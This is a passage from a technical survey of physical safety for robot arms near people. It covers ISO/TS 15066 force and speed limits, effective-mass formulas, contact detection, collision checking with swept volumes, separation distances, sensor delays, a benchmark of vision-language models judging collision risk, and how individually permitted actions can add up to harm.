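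The linear spring is harder to defend, because Behrens and Zimmermann found that tissue typically gives way easily at first and then stiffens. In the Fraunhofer impact tests with a small, hard probe, the median peak force on the back of the non-dominant hand was 85 N and the median compression was 6.3 mm. These figures give an average stiffness of about 13 N/mm, far below the model's 75 N/mm. A softer hand would receive less force at the same speed, so the model may overstate the force on the hand. Behrens and Zimmermann warn against combining new limits with old stiffness values, because tests would then give wrong results.

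### How heavy is a moving arm?

The example assumed a mass of 5 kg. For a real arm, ISO/TS 15066 calculates the effective mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload. Zanella and colleagues get 5.5 kg for a Franka Emika arm without a gripper. The rule doesn't account for the arm's posture or the direction of the contact, both of which affect how heavy the arm feels.

A more exact formula includes them:

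m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of contact, J is the Jacobian at the contact point and M is the matrix of the joints' inertias. Suppose the two-link arm from the earlier sections has weightless links, with 2 kg at the elbow and 1 kg at the gripper, and its shoulder is at 30° and its elbow at 60°. A hand that meets the gripper at right angles to the forearm feels only the gripper's 1 kg, because the elbow need not move. A hand that meets it along the line of the forearm has to push the elbow back as well and feels 3.7 kg. The half-mass rule gives 1.5 kg in both cases. For a trapped hand, it would therefore permit a speed 56 percent too high along the forearm and 18 percent too low at right angles to it.

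When the arm is fully stretched, the formula gives an infinite mass along its length, and the arm acts like a rigid strut. Kirschner and colleagues note that, under ISO/TS 15066, users should avoid contact in such near-singular postures.

Zanella and colleagues recommend the exact formula because it usually permits higher speeds and also identifies postures in which the half-mass rule is unsafe. The formula needs an accurate model of the arm and an estimate of the contact direction, which the robot has to predict before contact. Measurements by Kirschner and colleagues show that the prediction can fail even then.

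### A brief blow to a trapped hand

If a robot hits a hand lying on a table and pulls back within a tenth of a second, the contact is quasi-static under the definition at the start of ISO/TS 15066, because the hand could not recoil. But a later passage associates short duration with transient contact. Kirschner and colleagues found a published guide that classes any contact of up to half a second as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards.

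They calculated the speeds that the competing interpretations would allow for four commercial arms. With the transient limit and the mass of a free hand, the arms could move at 1.25 to 1.29 m/s. They did not test these speeds because they expected forces above 500 N, the maximum load for their measuring device. With the same limit but an infinite hand mass, the arms could move at 0.28 to 0.40 m/s. They tested these speeds on a device that imitates a trapped hand, at a central and an outer position in each arm's workspace. If the model were right, every force in the table would be close to 280 N.

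| Robot | Speed | Force, central position | Force, outer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |
| Franka Emika, exact mass formula | 0.55 m/s | 413 N | 347 N |

Moving the contact point by 10 or 20 cm changed the force by 61 to 135 N. The exact formula gave the Franka arm a mass of 2.9 kg, which allowed a higher speed, but the measured forces were well over the limit in both positions. The half-mass rule did better on this arm, perhaps by luck. Kirschner and colleagues explain that the force on a trapped body part also depends on how sensitively the robot detects contact and how quickly it brakes. Neither mass formula includes these factors.

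They recommend measuring contact force instead of calculating it. Measuring one contact point for one body part took about 0.87 hours, and three points with two body parts would take more than five. That is feasible for an arm that repeats one path, but when a VLA model controls the arm, nobody can list the contact points in advance. Measurements could still help by mapping how force varies with speed and position across the workspace, as the team has done.

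Kirschner and colleagues also propose separate terms for whether the body part can move and for how long the force lasts. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the final draft of the 2025 standard distinguishes constrained from unconstrained contacts and divides each into a transient and a quasi-static phase.

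### How much speed caution costs

A robot that cannot determine whether a hand might get trapped, or its arm's effective mass in a given direction, has to use worst-case assumptions. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much these assumptions reduce the permitted speed of a Franka Emika arm without a gripper. Their baseline is the average permitted speed when the body part can recoil and the robot uses the exact mass formula.

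| Body region | Baseline speed | Loss from half-mass rule | Loss from assuming clamping | Loss from both | Speed left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 10% | 74% | 86% | 0.31 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.69 m/s | 22% | 63% | 80% | 0.34 m/s |
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 43% | 51% | 73% | 0.42 m/s |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 30% | 15% | 53% | 0.10 m/s |

Assuming that clamping is possible lowers the speed limit most for hands, because they are light and recoil easily when free. A robot that can't tell which body part it might hit has to apply the limit for the face everywhere. Under the half-mass rule, that limit is 0.15 m/s if clamping is impossible and 0.10 m/s if it is possible, which is 90 or 94 percent below the baseline for the chest.

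The absolute speeds for the hand look too high. With the stiffness and hand mass from ISO/TS 15066, they correspond to limits of about 400 N for an impact and 200 N for clamping, whereas Svarny and colleagues quote 280 and 140 N. Zanella and colleagues may have multiplied the pressure limits by an area of 1 cm². The higher limits hardly affect the percentages, because the impact limit is twice the clamping limit in both pairs.

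A robot can recover most of the lost speed only if it can recognise body parts and judge whether they could be trapped against something behind them. Zanella and colleagues write that most industrial installations lack such perception. Thumm and colleagues built a safety filter, the SARA shield, that applies different energy limits to the two types of contact.

The final draft of the 2025 standard also contained a simpler option that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots exceed the force limits even at that speed. The collision model supports their objection. At 0.25 m/s, a trapped hand receives more than 140 N if the robot's effective mass is above 4.2 kg, and more than 280 N if it is above 16.7 kg.

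### Detecting a contact

An arm can notice a contact without a force sensor in its gripper. Its software calculates the torque that each joint should need for the current motion and compares it with the torque the motor supplies. The difference is the torque from outside:

τ_ext = M q̈ + C q̇ + g − τ

The terms on the right are the torque for accelerating the arm, the torque from interactions between moving joints, the torque against gravity, and the motor torque. Some robots estimate the motor torque from the electric current, although friction in the gears makes this less precise. The KUKA iiwa has a torque sensor in every joint. Svarny and colleagues set the robot to stop when the external torque exceeded 10 Nm.

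The same torque threshold can correspond to very different forces. On the two-link arm, a 16 N push on the gripper at right angles to the line from the shoulder produces 10 Nm at the shoulder. A push straight towards the shoulder produces no torque there and must reach 59 N to produce 10 Nm at the elbow. If the arm is fully stretched, a push along it produces no torque in either joint, however hard it is, so the arm may not detect the contact in the posture where it is most rigid.

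Stopping after contact comes too late for the first force peak. In the collision model, the force peaks after

t = (π/2) √(μ/k)

The force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact for the free hand and 13 for the trapped one. A controller that runs 250 times a second completes about one cycle in 4 milliseconds. Even if the Franka arm's shoulder started braking at its limit of 10 rad/s² on contact, the gripper would slow by only 0.03 m/s before the peak when hitting the free hand at 1.4 m/s. When hitting the trapped hand at 0.23 m/s, it would slow by 0.08 m/s, which would help, but a real robot first has to detect the contact. Thumm and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that braking after contact barely reduces the initial peak and is mainly useful against the sustained force that follows.

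The first peak therefore has to stay low through low speed, low mass or padding. Svarny and colleagues made 2,250 collision measurements with two collaborative arms and one industrial arm, with and without a soft, pressure-sensitive skin. In impacts where the struck object could move, the padding alone reduced the force by about 40 percent. They add the energy that the padding absorbs to the collision model:

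½ μ v² = F²/(2k) + ½ k_s d²

Padding with a stiffness k_s of 3,000 N/m and a compressible thickness d of 16 mm absorbs 0.38 J. For the trapped hand and the 5 kg robot, this would raise the permitted speed from 0.23 to 0.45 m/s.

Manufacturers' safety presets cannot replace these calculations. The second most restrictive preset on the UR10e in that study allowed a tool speed of 0.75 m/s and a tool force of 120 N. The force is below the 140 N limit for sustained pressure on the hand, but the speed is almost three times the 0.26 m/s that Svarny and colleagues calculate for an unpadded UR10e and a trapped hand, even with the higher limit of 280 N. The least restrictive preset allowed 5 m/s and 250 N.

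### Limiting energy directly

Because the collision model is about energy, a controller can limit energy directly. Benzi and colleagues use an energy tank, a software variable that tracks how much energy the motors may still put into the arm. Speeding up the arm draws energy from the tank, and slowing it down returns energy. As long as nothing outside pushes the arm, the sum of its kinetic energy and the energy in the tank stays constant, so its kinetic energy can never exceed that sum.

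The limit for the trapped hand is 0.13 J, so the arm starts at rest with 0.13 J in the tank. At 0.2 m/s, a 5 kg arm carries 0.10 J, which leaves 0.03 J in the tank. If the policy then outputs a force of 50 N in the direction of motion for 4 milliseconds, it would add 50 × 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.04 J, so the controller scales the force down to three quarters and keeps its direction. A force of zero is always allowed, so the calculation always has a solution.

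This method counts the energy supplied, so it doesn't need an accurate model of the arm's mass. It also works regardless of what chooses the motion. Zanella and colleagues cite an experiment in which a learning agent completed its task within such an energy limit. The proof by Benzi and colleagues covers free motion. For cases where a person pushes the arm, they add a variable damper that removes excess energy. They tested the method only in simulation.

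Limiting the robot's whole kinetic energy to what the tissue can absorb amounts to assuming that every body part is trapped. Zanella and colleagues criticise this as too cautious for the general case. For the free hand in the example, it would limit the energy to 0.52 J and the speed to 0.46 m/s instead of 1.4 m/s. Benzi and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid conservative assumptions, but it relies on this one.

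The size of the tank is difficult to choose because a small one may run empty before the robot finishes its task, and a very large one never intervenes. A tank of any finite size guarantees that the robot is passive, meaning that it cannot generate unlimited energy by itself. Zanella and colleagues warn that passivity does not ensure safety, since a passive robot can still release a dangerous amount of stored energy quickly. Some controllers therefore also limit power, the rate at which energy flows.

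### Sharp edges and held objects

Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 assumes blunt surfaces and tells users to avoid sharp contact in all cases. Thumm and colleagues report a laboratory study in which the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage when sharp and edged objects were pressed against trapped tissue. In a follow-up study of body parts that could recoil, critical skin injuries occurred only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher.

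A robot's own surface can be padded, but the objects it holds may be sharp. Suppose its gripper holds a kitchen knife, and 2 cm of the blade, 0.1 mm wide at the edge, touches somebody's abdomen. The contact area is 0.02 cm². The limit of 140 N/cm² in ISO/TS 15066 allows the blade to press with up to 2.8 N, and the 40 N/cm² that Behrens and Pliske propose allows 0.8 N. The two-link arm with its 10 Nm threshold would not react below 16 N. Lowering the threshold so that the arm reacts at 3 N would not work, because lifting a 300 g cup already takes that much force. The robot can estimate an object's weight from its joint torques, but it can't detect a blade that way.

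## How can a monitor tell that a motion will hit something?

A robot holding a knife must avoid all contact with people, so its monitor has to predict contact instead of reacting to it. A collision check represents the robot and its surroundings as simple shapes, calculates where the robot's shapes will be during the planned motion, and measures how close they come to anything else.

### Measuring the distance

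Comparing the exact surfaces of a robot and a room takes too long, so collision checkers commonly cover each link with spheres or capsules. A capsule is all the points within a fixed distance of a line segment, which form a cylinder with rounded ends. Ellipsoids can fit more closely, but Thumm, Frei and colleagues write in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) that formal checks often don't need that accuracy and that spheres and capsules are faster to compare.

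The signed distance between two shapes is positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. For two capsules, it is the distance between their centre lines minus both radii.

In this example, the two-link arm from the earlier sections has its shoulder at 30° and its elbow at 60°. Its forearm runs from (0.35, 0.20) to (0.35, 0.50) in metres, and we give it a radius of 5 cm. A glass with a radius of 4 cm stands at (0.50, 0.40). The signed distance is 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.06 m, so the arm is clear. If the next action turns the shoulder to 20°, forward kinematics puts the forearm's centre line 0.077 m from the centre of the glass. The signed distance is then −0.013 m, so the monitor should block the action.

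The number of spheres affects how often a monitor raises false alarms. If three equal spheres cover this forearm, each needs a radius of 7.1 cm and bulges 2.1 cm beyond the real surface. With six spheres, the bulge shrinks to 0.6 cm. According to *MorphIt* (2025), the hand-made model of a Franka arm in cuRobo, a widely used motion-planning library, averages six spheres per link. More spheres take more computing time, and *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) estimates that collision queries already take up 90 percent of the computation in planners that search by random sampling.

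### Collisions between two checks

The simplest monitor measures the distance at each posture in an action chunk. Suppose a gripper finger 2 cm thick moves at 1 m/s towards a glass 6 cm wide. At ten postures a second, the finger travels 10 cm between checks. It overlaps the glass for 8 cm of its travel, so in one case out of five, no check falls within the overlap and the monitor reports a clear path. Son, Jung and Kim (2025), in *NeuralSVCD for Efficient Swept Volume Collision Detection*, call this kind of missed collision a tunnelling error.

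More frequent checks reduce the problem, but it's hard to say how frequent they must be. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) requires that no point of the robot sweeps across an obstacle, or across the gap between two obstacles, from one check to the next. A fixed step in joint angle can ensure this only with many unnecessary checks, because the same turn of the shoulder moves the gripper much further when the arm is straight than when it is folded. Finding the right step means searching all postures and all points on the robot for the worst case, which the paper describes as a hard optimisation problem.

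A swept volume avoids the gaps. It contains every point that the robot occupies at any time during the motion:

SV = ⋃ V(q(t)), for all t from start to finish

Here V(q) is the space the robot fills in posture q. The finger's swept volume over one 10 cm step is an unbroken block 12 cm long, so it overlaps any glass in the finger's path. The signed distance from the swept volume to each obstacle therefore determines whether the whole motion is free of collisions.

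Exact swept volumes take a lot of computation for an arm with several joints. A common shortcut is to wrap the start and end postures of each step in one convex shape. Son and colleagues note that this shape is exact only if the part moves without turning. When a straight arm 0.7 m long turns by 30° in one step, the gripper's arc bulges 2.4 cm beyond the straight line between its two end positions. A step of 10° reduces the error to 3 mm.

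Continuous collision detection looks for the time of first contact. One method works from the clearance between the arm and an obstacle. If the forearm is 6 cm from a stationary glass and no part of the arm moves faster than 1 m/s, the forearm cannot touch the glass for 60 milliseconds. The checker skips ahead in the motion by that time, measures the clearance again, and repeats until the motion ends or the gap closes.

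Gaps between checks cause many collisions in cluttered scenes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, ran a standard planner on six simulated tasks, such as reaching into a bookshelf or a cage. The planner's paths had passed checks at separate postures, but continuous checks against the full scene found collisions in 53 to 93 percent of trials. Some of these collisions may stem from differences in the scene model rather than gaps between checks. Adjusting the paths with a learned swept volume lowered the collision rate to between 5 and 65 percent, depending on the task.

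In a dish-rack task, Son and colleagues used the same planner and neural collision detector to compare checking separate postures with checking the whole motion. Checking the whole motion raised the success rate from 8.5 to 99.3 percent. In a second task, where two arms put a peg into a slot, the rate rose less, from 82.2 to 92.8 percent. The detector was right in about 95 percent of deliberately difficult cases, where objects barely touched or barely missed each other. That makes it useful for planning, but one error in twenty close cases is too many for a final safety check. The detector also needs complete 3D models of every object, which a robot in a home kitchen doesn't have.

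The extra computation for continuous checking can fit within a control loop. In *ColNav* (2026), checking 35 candidate paths against five moving targets took 2 milliseconds when the checker tested only separate points in time, 42 milliseconds with a conventional swept check and 22 milliseconds with the proposed method. The comparison overstates the extra time that continuous checking takes, because the checker that tested separate points in time used simple boxes.

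### Predicting where a person will be

People move while the robot carries out its plan, so a monitor must also predict where they will be. The simplest method is to assume that a hand keeps its current velocity. If the hand is moving sideways at 0.5 m/s, its predicted position after 0.4 seconds is 20 cm further along. If the person immediately reverses the hand at the same speed, the prediction is wrong by 40 cm.

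Simple prediction can make up for slower replanning. Chen and colleagues simulated obstacles that swung back and forth near an arm, and predicted their paths with a Kalman filter, which estimates position and speed from noisy measurements. The arm collided in 28 percent of runs when it replanned 15 times a second. A learned policy that reacted only to current positions collided in 44 percent of runs at the same rate, and in 29 percent when it replanned 100 times a second. The two systems also differ in other ways, and people move less regularly than swinging obstacles.

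Learned predictors use recordings of human motion to anticipate how each joint of the body will move. In *Digital-Twin Evaluation for Proactive Human–Robot Collision Avoidance via Prediction-Guided A-RRT* (2025), Murugesan, Mathiazhagan and colleagues report that their system kept more than 25 cm of clearance in all 50 trials. But the robot was simulated, and replanning could take almost two seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover over 3 m.

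The most cautious method computes a reachable set, which is all the states a system can be in at a given time. The only assumption about a person is a maximum speed. At 1.6 m/s, a hand could be anywhere within 64 cm of its current position after 0.4 seconds. The robot's own reachable set is much smaller because the monitor has the planned path and only needs to allow for a small tracking error. The SARA shield, by Thumm and colleagues, enlarges the person's set by the largest measurement error and delay, then tests whether the capsules of any body part and any robot link could meet before the arm has stopped.

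| Method | Assumption about the hand | Region to avoid after 0.4 s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Keeps its speed and direction | The hand, 20 cm further along | Misses sudden turns |
| Learned prediction | Moves like the people in the data | A sphere around each predicted joint | Misses unfamiliar movements |
| Reachable set | Never exceeds 1.6 m/s | Everything within 64 cm | Raises many false alarms |

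The limit on human speed is an assumption. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes speeds of 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand from the standard ISO 13855. The SARA shield used 1.6 m/s for every body part, so a hand moving faster than that could leave the shield's predicted region.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues tried to shrink the regions while keeping the guarantee. Their system estimates the positions of a person's joints from two cameras, predicts their next positions and the uncertainty, and sizes the regions by conformal calibration, the method described earlier for speed thresholds. The regions had about one-eighth the volume of worst-case regions (7.6 times smaller), which corresponds to about half the radius.

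They bound the rate of dangerous failures at 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 99.999 percent confidence. That is just within the range for performance level d, a reliability class that collaborative robots commonly have to reach, but they stress that this alone does not earn the rating. The figure assumes that a person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If someone were there all the time and errors were equally frequent, the bound would be about 25 times the upper limit for that class. The bound also holds only for movements like those in the test data and for a single person who is present throughout. A second monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs and replaces them with earlier predictions, which reduced interruptions by 24 percent in real operation.

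### False alarms and missed collisions

A larger safety margin makes a monitor miss fewer collisions but also block more harmless motions. Chen and colleagues set the margin from the uncertainty:

margin = α √(σ_model² + σ_sensor²)

The two σ values are the standard deviations of the errors in the predicted swept volume and in the measured obstacle position. With values of 4.4 mm and 20 mm, the combined standard deviation is 20.5 mm, and α = 2 gives a margin of 41 mm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a motion predicted to pass exactly 41 mm from the obstacle has a 2.3 percent chance of hitting it.

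A test with 150 obstacles and 2 cm of sensor noise compared three margin settings. Without a margin, 20 percent of the paths collided and 78 percent succeeded. A margin of α = 1 reduced collisions to 9 percent and raised success to 81 percent. With α = 2, none of the 100 paths collided, but success fell to 69 percent.

A rule that never misses a danger may still be useless in practice if it stops the robot too often. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) analyse a rule that ignores depth and stops the robot whenever a person's sideways distance from it is small. The sideways distance can never exceed the true distance, so the rule catches every danger if the positions are accurate. But when they placed simulated robots in real recordings of pedestrians, only 6 to 32 percent of the rule's stops were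 necessary.

### How far away must the robot stay?

Speed and separation monitoring is the standard method for keeping a moving robot from reaching a person. The robot must stop before contact, even if the person walks towards it. *Safe physical HRI* gives the minimum distance as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and brakes at a constant rate. The person approaches at 1.6 m/s.

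| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 1 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | Assumed, together with the two errors below | 0.10 m |
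| Z_d, Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Included in the 0.10 m above | |
| S_p | Minimum distance | | 0.99 m |

The person's movement makes up almost two thirds of the distance, so reacting and stopping sooner shortens it most. If the robot moves at half the speed and stops in half the time, the distance falls to 0.59 m. Every extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 m. If the robot could detect people only when its VLA model received a new image, every 400 milliseconds as in *LIBERO-RIG*, the distance would be at least 1.77 m. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor and a separate, faster loop.

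The 0.10 m allowance for intrusion and errors can easily be too small. For light curtains, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives the intrusion distance as C = 8(d − 14), where d is the smallest object, in millimetres, that the curtain reliably detects. When d is 30 mm, C alone is 128 mm.

Published examples can give shorter separation distances than real installations need. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m for a UR10e, before adding intrusion and the error in the person's position. It assumes a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 50 mm, but an arm that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s travels 250 mm in that time. The reaction time of 4 milliseconds also covers only two control cycles and leaves out the sensor's delay. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot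 Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 m for a smaller arm moving at only 0.5 m/s, with a stopping time of 0.4 seconds.

The required distance also changes as the equipment ages. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), weaker braking, 60 milliseconds of extra reaction time and 0.1 m more sensing uncertainty add 0.96 m to the required distance, bringing it to 2.86 m. The weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of the increase.

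If the monitor measures the person's speed, it can use that speed instead of 1.6 m/s. For a person standing still, the distance in the example would shrink from 0.99 to 0.35 m, which is too close if the person suddenly steps forward. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also includes the person's acceleration and predicts the smallest distance over the robot's reaction and braking time.

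Humanoids make two terms harder to determine. Their stopping time depends on how they keep their balance and where they are in a step, so an installer has to use the longest time measured. A humanoid may also walk towards the person, which adds its walking speed to the speed of its arm.

### When the sensors are late or wrong

Every distance in these calculations comes from a measurement that is already out of date. *OmniRobotHome* (2026), a home laboratory with many cameras, takes 131 milliseconds from exposure to produce a complete human pose and 111 milliseconds to produce an object's pose. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 21 cm in 131 milliseconds. *Depth-Aware Path Planning and Collision Avoidance for Robotic Nursing Assistants* (2026) compares the time stamps of its images and rejects those that are too old. It is sensible to reject old object positions too, because a cup may have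 moved since the robot last saw it.

Depth cameras also add errors. In *FRESHR-GSI* (2025), a camera on the working robot misjudged the distance to a person by 11.3 percent on average and the person's speed by 16.6 percent. At 1 m, the average distance error is about 11 cm, which exceeds the whole allowance in the worked example. A second robot watching from the side roughly halved the distance error.

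Small sensing errors matter most in tight spaces. Among Chen and colleagues' 150 obstacles, a planner that treated the measured positions as exact collided in 40 percent of trials with perfect sensing and in 68 percent with 2 cm of noise.

Adding a margin around a measured position doesn't help if the camera misses the person. In the pedestrian recordings, Taiwo and Ekechi's detector found only 43 percent of the people in one scene and 26 percent in another. In the first scene, a simulated robot with a 0.5 m stopping distance missed 41 percent of the moments when somebody was too close. Adding two standard deviations to the stopping distance reduced this to 15 percent, but increased the time the robot spent stopped unnecessarily from 1 to 12 percent. In the second scene, the robot missed 47 percent even with the larger distance. The cameras were elevated and the people were far away, so a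 camera next to a robot arm should detect a larger share of people. The robot also kept moving whenever the detector found nobody, which is the wrong default for a safety system.

A person may also disappear behind a cupboard or the robot's own arm. Filters that assume constant velocity can bridge a short gap, but *Seeing Through Occlusion* (2026) found that the estimated depth of a hidden arm drifted steadily during a long one. A reachable set is safer because it grows for as long as the person is out of sight. After one second at 1.6 m/s, it extends 1.6 m in every direction, and a nearby robot will usually have to stop. The humanoid in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) must stop as soon as its depth camera disconnects. A disconnection is easy to detect, but nothing signals that a working camera has overlooked a person.

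### Can a vision-language model judge the risk?

A vision-language model accepts images and answers in words, so a developer might ask it whether the robot is about to hit something. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests this with TouchSafeBench, a benchmark built from 2,940 simulated episodes in which a mobile robot with an arm shares a home with a person. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on human opinion.

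Each question included images from three moments. In the first task, the model had to decide whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the second, it had to predict whether either kind of collision was about to happen, usually within a second. Both tasks had 450 clips, divided equally among the three answers.

Wang and colleagues scored the models by macro-F1, which calculates a score for each of the three answers from missed events and false alarms, then averages the three scores. A perfect model scores 100 percent, and random guessing scores about 33. GPT-5.5 was best at recognising contact, with 56 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at early warning, with 51 percent. A human expert who saw all four camera views scored 74 percent for recognising contact and 75 percent for early warning.

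GPT-5.5, given images from the robot's arm and the person's head, raised false alarms in 77 percent of near misses, where the robot and the person came close without touching. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model trained for robotics, did so in 34 percent, but its overall macro-F1 was no better. A robot that stopped at every alarm from GPT-5.5 could hardly work near people.

The models recognised contact with furniture and walls least often, in 21 percent of cases on average, compared with 39 percent for contact with the person. Sometimes a wall filled the arm camera's image, and the model still concluded that the robot's body was elsewhere. The human expert also found these contacts hard to recognise without outside cameras, because no view showed the whole robot.

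Depth images did not consistently improve the results. To calculate a clearance, the models would have needed the robot's dimensions and posture and the position of each camera, but they received only a short text description of the robot. The benchmark therefore measures how well the models can replace a geometric check, and provides little evidence of how they would perform if given the results of one. Wang and colleagues did not test a geometric checker for comparison.

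In the same test on real recordings of a robot among walking people, GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether proximity was dangerous in 52 percent of clips, which is no better than chance for two possible answers. Its answer matched its own distance estimate in 49 of 50 clips, but those estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (0.24). The errors therefore arose mainly in measuring the scene, which depth sensors and forward kinematics already do well.

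### When the robot is supposed to touch something

A keep-out zone around every object would prevent a robot from picking up a cup. The monitor has to let the fingers, but not the forearm, touch the cup. Once the robot has grasped the cup, the monitor has to treat it as part of the robot, because the cup can now hit things too.

Handing the cup to a person is harder, because the separation rule makes the robot stop before it reaches the hand. In *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues write the rule as v ≤ d/T_s, where v is the robot's speed toward the person, d is the distance between them and T_s is the stopping time. With a stopping time of 0.5 seconds, a robot 5 cm away may approach at no more than 0.10 m/s.

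They therefore add the speed at which a contact would stay within the force limits. For a 14 kg robot and a trapped upper arm, this is 0.23 m/s, so the robot may move at 0.33 m/s from 5 cm away and slow to 0.23 m/s by the time it touches the person. Their rule doesn't include the person's speed. Somebody who walks into the arm at 1.6 m/s would hit it at a relative speed of 1.83 m/s, eight times the speed calculated for the limit. The SARA shield also excludes this case, by assuming that people don't actively move into a harmful contact.

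The SARA shield also uses its geometry to decide which contact limit applies. A body part could be trapped against a table only if its reachable set meets both the robot and the table, the gap between them is no wider than the body part, and some point on the robot is moving towards the table. Checking only the closest point is not enough, because another part of the same link may be approaching the table while that point moves away. The shield applies the higher limit, for a body part that can recoil, if it can rule out at least one of these conditions and the body part cannot be caught between two robot links. This requires a model of every surface against which a person could be trapped, which a factory may have but a household robot would first have to build.

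## Why can permitted actions add up to harm?

A robot arm can push a glass off a table without breaking a limit at any step. The case for judging actions as a series rests on three premises:

1. Whether anyone or anything comes to harm depends on the state that the robot and its surroundings reach.
2. The effect of an action depends on the state that earlier actions have left behind.
3. In some states nothing has gone wrong yet, but no permitted action can prevent harm any more.

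If these premises hold, a check that examines only the current action can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Ma and colleagues write more generally that individually safe actions can combine into an unsafe whole. Learned policies add to the problem because they adapt poorly to a changed state. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) found in *EnvTrap* that policies often repeat nearly the same actions when a changed layout makes them hazardous.

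### Momentum

Suppose an arm moves towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 0.25 m to stop (v²/(2a)). At 20 actions a second, each action moves it 5 cm. A monitor checks 5 cm ahead and blocks any action that would make the arm touch the wall.

| Distance to the wall | Check on the next action | Impact speed if the arm brakes now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | Passes | None, the arm stops at the wall |
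| 0.20 m | Passes | 0.45 m/s |
| 0.15 m | Passes | 0.63 m/s |
| 0.10 m | Passes | 0.77 m/s |
| 0.05 m | Blocks | 0.89 m/s |

The monitor blocks an action so late that braking removes only a fifth of the arm's kinetic energy before impact. The monitor measures the state correctly at every step but tests only for contact.

From 0.20 m onwards, the arm is in an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states*, which introduced the concept, defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs, whatever trajectory the system follows. The definition accounts for how the robot can move and how the obstacles move. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 m from a wall.

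The region of such states grows with the square of the speed. At 5 cm/s, the same arm stops within 0.6 mm, so testing the next posture for contact is almost enough. LaValle notes that for a system without momentum, the region is no larger than the obstacle.

Moving obstacles enlarge the region. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, derives the distance at which a robot must react to an object approaching at speed v_b:

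d = (v + v_b)² / (2a)

If a trolley rolls towards the arm at 1 m/s, the arm has to react when the trolley is 1 m away instead of 0.25 m. The formula assumes that the robot brakes and then reverses until it retreats as fast as the trolley advances. An arm bolted to a table soon runs out of room to retreat, so a trolley that never stops will hit it whatever the starting state. The separation rule in the previous section is less demanding because it only requires the robot to stop before contact.

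Fraichard also shows that any fixed look-ahead time can be too short when objects move, because an unavoidable collision may lie just beyond it. If the scene is static, it is enough to look ahead by the stopping time, which for this arm is 0.5 seconds, or ten actions. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) sets a similar condition for a filter that uses braking as its fallback.

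Checking a whole action chunk is not enough by itself. Every posture in a chunk can be free of contact, yet the chunk can end with the arm 5 cm from the wall and still moving at 1 m/s.

Robots can run for a long time without revealing this weakness. Fraichard examined the collision avoidance of four robotic tour guides and an automated wheelchair, all of which had worked in crowds without noticeable collision problems. The tour guides' methods treated moving people as stationary, and the wheelchair's ignored collisions beyond a certain time. Fraichard conjectures that the people avoided the robots. Nobody tested this, but if it is right, a robot's record of avoiding collisions among attentive adults is weak evidence that it is safe around someone who reaches across a table without looking.

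### Small movements that add up

Suppose a policy pushes a glass towards the edge of a table by 1 mm per action, and the monitor allows 5 mm. The monitor permits every push, but if the glass's centre of gravity started 8 mm inside the edge, the glass tips over on the ninth. Tightening the limit to 0.5 mm only delays the fall until the seventeenth push, if each push moves the glass the full 0.5 mm.

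Caps on the change per command, like those in LeRobot, share this weakness. With the 5-degree cap on Trossen's research robot, 36 permitted commands can turn a joint by 180 degrees unless a position limit stops it.

A monitor can detect the drift by measuring from a fixed reference. If it stores the glass's starting position and limits the total displacement to 5 mm, it blocks the sixth push. It could also measure the glass's distance from the table's edge, which requires no memory, but the monitor must be able to recognise the edge.

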